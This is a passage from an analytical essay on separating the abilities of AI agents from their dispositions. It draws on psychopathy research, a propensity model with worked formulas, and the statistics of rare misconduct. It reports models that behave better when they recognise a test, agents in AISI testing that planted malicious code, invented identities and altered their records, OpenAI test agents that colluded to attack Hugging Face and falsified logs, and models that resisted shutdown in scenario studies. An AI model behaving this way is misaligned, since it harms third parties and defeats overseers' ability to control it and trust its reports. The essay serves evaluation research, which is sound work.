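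Even if this reply is right, it doesn't help an examiner much. Suppose an agent predicts exactly when an injured person will cry out and how badly they will say it hurts, but has no inclination to help. Nagel could say that the agent doesn't fully understand pain, but it would still get a perfect score for prediction. Prediction and control measure intelligence in Bostrom's sense, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent has the fuller understanding that might bring aims with it. Even an agent that can reflect on its goals may not change them.

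### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

People with psychopathy show little remorse or concern for others, and many have long criminal records. In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser tested whether such people understand morality. They gave moral dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. Some dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Others involved personal harm, such as pushing a man into the trolley's path to save the five.

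All three groups judged the impersonal harms more acceptable than the personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths have a normal understanding of right and wrong but don't regulate their behaviour accordingly.

The main group had 14 people, so if the psychopathic offenders' judgements had differed from the healthy group's by half a standard deviation, the study would have detected it only about one time in three. In 2012, Michael Koenigs and colleagues did find that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than other prisoners to accept the impersonal harms, and that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety were also more willing to accept the personal ones. The dilemmas are an odd test of knowing right from wrong, because healthy people disagree about them. The earlier study measured only judgements, so "don't care" was an inference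 from what psychologists already knew about psychopaths.

Other researchers have asked whether psychopaths can distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. In 1995 James Blair found that psychopathic patients said both kinds would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. He suggested that they wanted to look reformed. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) removed that incentive by telling 109 offenders that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs, so that condemning everything would not help. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at telling the two kinds apart. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathy was only weakly related to moral judgement, with correlations below 0.2.

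Philosophers who think that moral understanding must move people to act have another objection. Michael Smith compared someone who makes correct moral judgements but is never moved by them to a blind person who uses an instrument to name colours correctly. Such a person may know only what others call wrong. Perhaps so, but an interviewer who hears the right answers can't tell the difference. On the evidence so far, psychopathic offenders differ much more from other people in how they behave than in how they answer questions about morality. (Part of the difference in behaviour is there by definition, because the usual psychopathy checklist counts past offences.)

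### Measuring what an AI model tends to do

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Toby Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) proposes that AI developers evaluate separately whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it has a propensity to do so. These questions need different tests, because asking a model to write a computer virus can show whether it is able to, but not whether it would write one unasked. Evaluators have kept this distinction. METR (2026), for example, addresses "Would AI agents attempt harmful actions?" under a separate heading, and rates incidents by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it did to hide this.

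Psychologists have a standard formula for ability. If an agent has ability θ and a task has difficulty b, its chance of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The chance of success always rises with ability, and the slope a determines how sharply. With a slope of 1, an agent two points below the task's difficulty succeeds 12% of the time, an agent at that level 50%, and an agent two points above it 88%.

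More of a propensity can help or hurt, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so an agent that wants the most money on average should take the second. A reckless agent goes for the $500, and an overcautious one takes the $10. Each task therefore has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the agent does best between them:

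P = σ(a′(θ − l)) σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here θ is the agent's level of the propensity, r is half the distance between the limits, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the chance of success exactly 1 at the middle of the band. The adjusted slope a′ keeps the chance close to one half at each limit, even when the band is narrow.

For the gamble, the researchers set the limits on a scale of risk aversion at −3 and 1. With a = 1, r is 2 and a′ is about 1.65, which gives these results:

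| Risk aversion | Chance of choosing the $30 gamble |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.04 |

If a task has no upper limit on the propensity, so that too much of it never hurts, the formula becomes the same as the one for ability.

The limits on what ability shows about an agent's behaviour depend on what the examiner counts as success. For example, a traveller who needs $10 for a bed tonight should take a certain $10 over a gamble for more. The limits also depend on the stakes. An agent with a slight preference for red will wrongly choose a red pot containing $100 over a blue one containing $101, but may choose the blue pot if it contains $200.

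To measure a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that ability wouldn't matter much, and had a language model estimate each question's limits. They then calculated the θ that made the tested model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. They measured four propensities this way: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about.

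The researchers tested 12 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and smaller models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Without instructions about caution, Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.79, GPT-4o −1.34, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 1.10. For the gamble above, the formula with a slope of 1 gives these three models chances of about 0.63, 0.99 and 0.49, respectively. When the researchers told the models to be more or less cautious, in seven steps, the measured propensity usually followed the instructions closely. A few models resisted or responded erratically.

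### Do propensities improve predictions?

A measure of propensity is useful only if it helps predict behaviour elsewhere. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right. Some classifiers used only ratings of the abilities each question required, while others also used ratings of the propensities it called for. The researchers compared the two kinds on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service entrance questions, with 12 models from four families (not quite the same 12 as before).

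Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. On benchmarks the classifiers hadn't seen in training, the propensity ratings raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068) and improved the predictions for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks the classifiers had trained on, the gain was 0.0015, which was not significant (p = 0.38).

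A gain of 0.019 is small, about two more pairs ranked correctly out of every hundred. But the questions were mostly exam questions, which give an agent's tendencies little chance to affect the answers. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social situations, though they haven't tested this. The classifiers also used ratings of the questions instead of the models' measured propensities, so the gain is only indirect evidence that those measurements predict anything.

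In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues extended the method to 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and psychopathy, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which has 8,376 questions. One language model wrote the questions to fit particular limits, and another estimated the limits without seeing the intended ones. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of questions, and on 83.2% their upper and lower limits each differed by at most one level. But one level can matter. If the upper limit for the gamble were 2 instead of 1, a model with a risk aversion of 1 would have a predicted chance of 0.85 instead of 0.54. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system, and they acknowledge that agreement between two language models doesn't show that the limits are right.

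Measured tendencies can also change drastically with a few words of instruction. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios that tempt an AI system to avoid shutdown, copy itself or deceive its operators. One 30-billion-parameter version responded in these ways 81.69% of the time when the prompt ended with an emphasis on uninterrupted completion of the task, and 2.82% of the time when it ended with a demand for transparency and obedience to overrides. The model's abilities were the same in both cases. Either figure alone is an incomplete measure of the model's propensity, because a propensity includes the circumstances in which the behavior occurs.

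### No misconduct in 300 runs

Suppose a tester runs a system 300 times and it never misbehaves. If the runs are independent and the system misbehaves at a rate p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. By the usual 5% threshold, the test therefore can't rule out rates up to about 1%, or about 10,000 incidents in a million uses. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without misbehavior.

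This calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary use. A pilot who would take a bribe may make 300 honest trips because nobody offers him one. Suppose a tempting situation arises in 1 use out of 1,000, and a system misbehaves in 20% of such situations. It then misbehaves in 1 use out of 5,000, and 300 ordinary runs would include no misbehavior 94% of the time. Testers may learn the 20% rate faster by creating tempting situations on purpose, but to predict the number of incidents they must also know how often such situations arise in real use.

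### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this.

Language models can often recognise a test too, without being programmed to. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of doing so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Further experiments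 suggested that this awareness reduced covert rule-breaking, so the training may have improved o3's behaviour less outside tests than in them.

For example, a system might misbehave 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.5%. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in real use will be 5%, ten times the measured rate.

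The error could also go the other way. An agent that thinks it is playing a hacking game with imaginary victims may do things it wouldn't do to real ones. This makes one of the July 2026 incidents hard to interpret.

### The AISI incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network when some of them began acting against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported AISI's disclosure on 4 August. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 runs, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

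In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

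Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each if the runs were divided evenly, and a model with no incidents in nine runs could still have a rate as high as 28%. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

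The report contains evidence about both ability and disposition. The agents wrote malicious code and created false identities, so they were able to do those things. Their most serious attempts failed, so the incident doesn't show that they could deceive a careful maintainer. They tried without anyone telling them to, which is evidence of a disposition under the conditions of the test. AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

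AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, and described the evidence so far as mixed. If Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it knew to be real, though the maintainer would have been in the same danger.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A larger incident happened earlier in July, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and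 about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they believed that a second check, based on the records of their work, would disqualify them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have succeeded by submitting the codes. If they had understood the test better, they might not have attacked Hugging Face, even with the same aims.

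OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. Predicting what such agents will do requires knowing whether they can find each other.

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group. That choice is evidence about their disposition. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might partly explain why they joined. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to participate.

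The incident shows more about the ability of the group than about that of its members. Agents shared stolen passwords, divided up the work and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the others. METR believes that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Measuring each agent's ability separately would have underestimated the danger.

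Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own commands. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and obvious trials, but couldn't rule out cases it had missed. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse them. They didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

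The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These incidents show that such behaviour is possible, but nobody can calculate its rate without knowing how many times agents faced similar situations and behaved well.

### Isn't self-restraint an ability?

One objection is that ability and disposition can't be cleanly separated, because holding back is itself an ability that an agent may lack. A pilot who drinks before work may be disposed to drink, unable to stop, or both. A language model can't refuse a harmful request if it can't recognise that it's harmful. Courts have struggled with the same problem when defendants say they couldn't control themselves.

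The experiments with language models give the objection some support. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told Llama 3.2 to be more willing to speak on things it didn't know, it stayed cautious, and they couldn't tell whether it was resisting or was bad at following the instruction. In Hoscilowicz's tests, demands for transparency and obedience reduced misconduct to between 3% and 10% in models with further training to follow instructions, but only to about 24% in models without it. The models without that training may have been less able to restrain themselves, or just less able to follow any instruction.

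An action can depend on both ability and disposition, but an examiner can test each separately by changing the agent's reasons for acting and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If a model stops trying to avoid shutdown when instructed to accept being overridden, it was able to stop, and its earlier behaviour reflected a disposition. If it keeps trying despite clear instructions and strong incentives, it is more likely that it can't stop, though a strong aim to avoid shutdown could have the same effect.

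By this standard, the AISI incident doesn't show that Mythos 5 couldn't restrain itself, because nobody had told it not to deceive people. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to judge. Those agents knowingly broke clear instructions. One agent's refusal suggests that restraint was possible, but another agent with a different history might have found it harder.

Unlike courts, AI testers can often rerun the same model in the same situation, with a warning added or the message board removed. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents. In the Hugging Face case, investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers.
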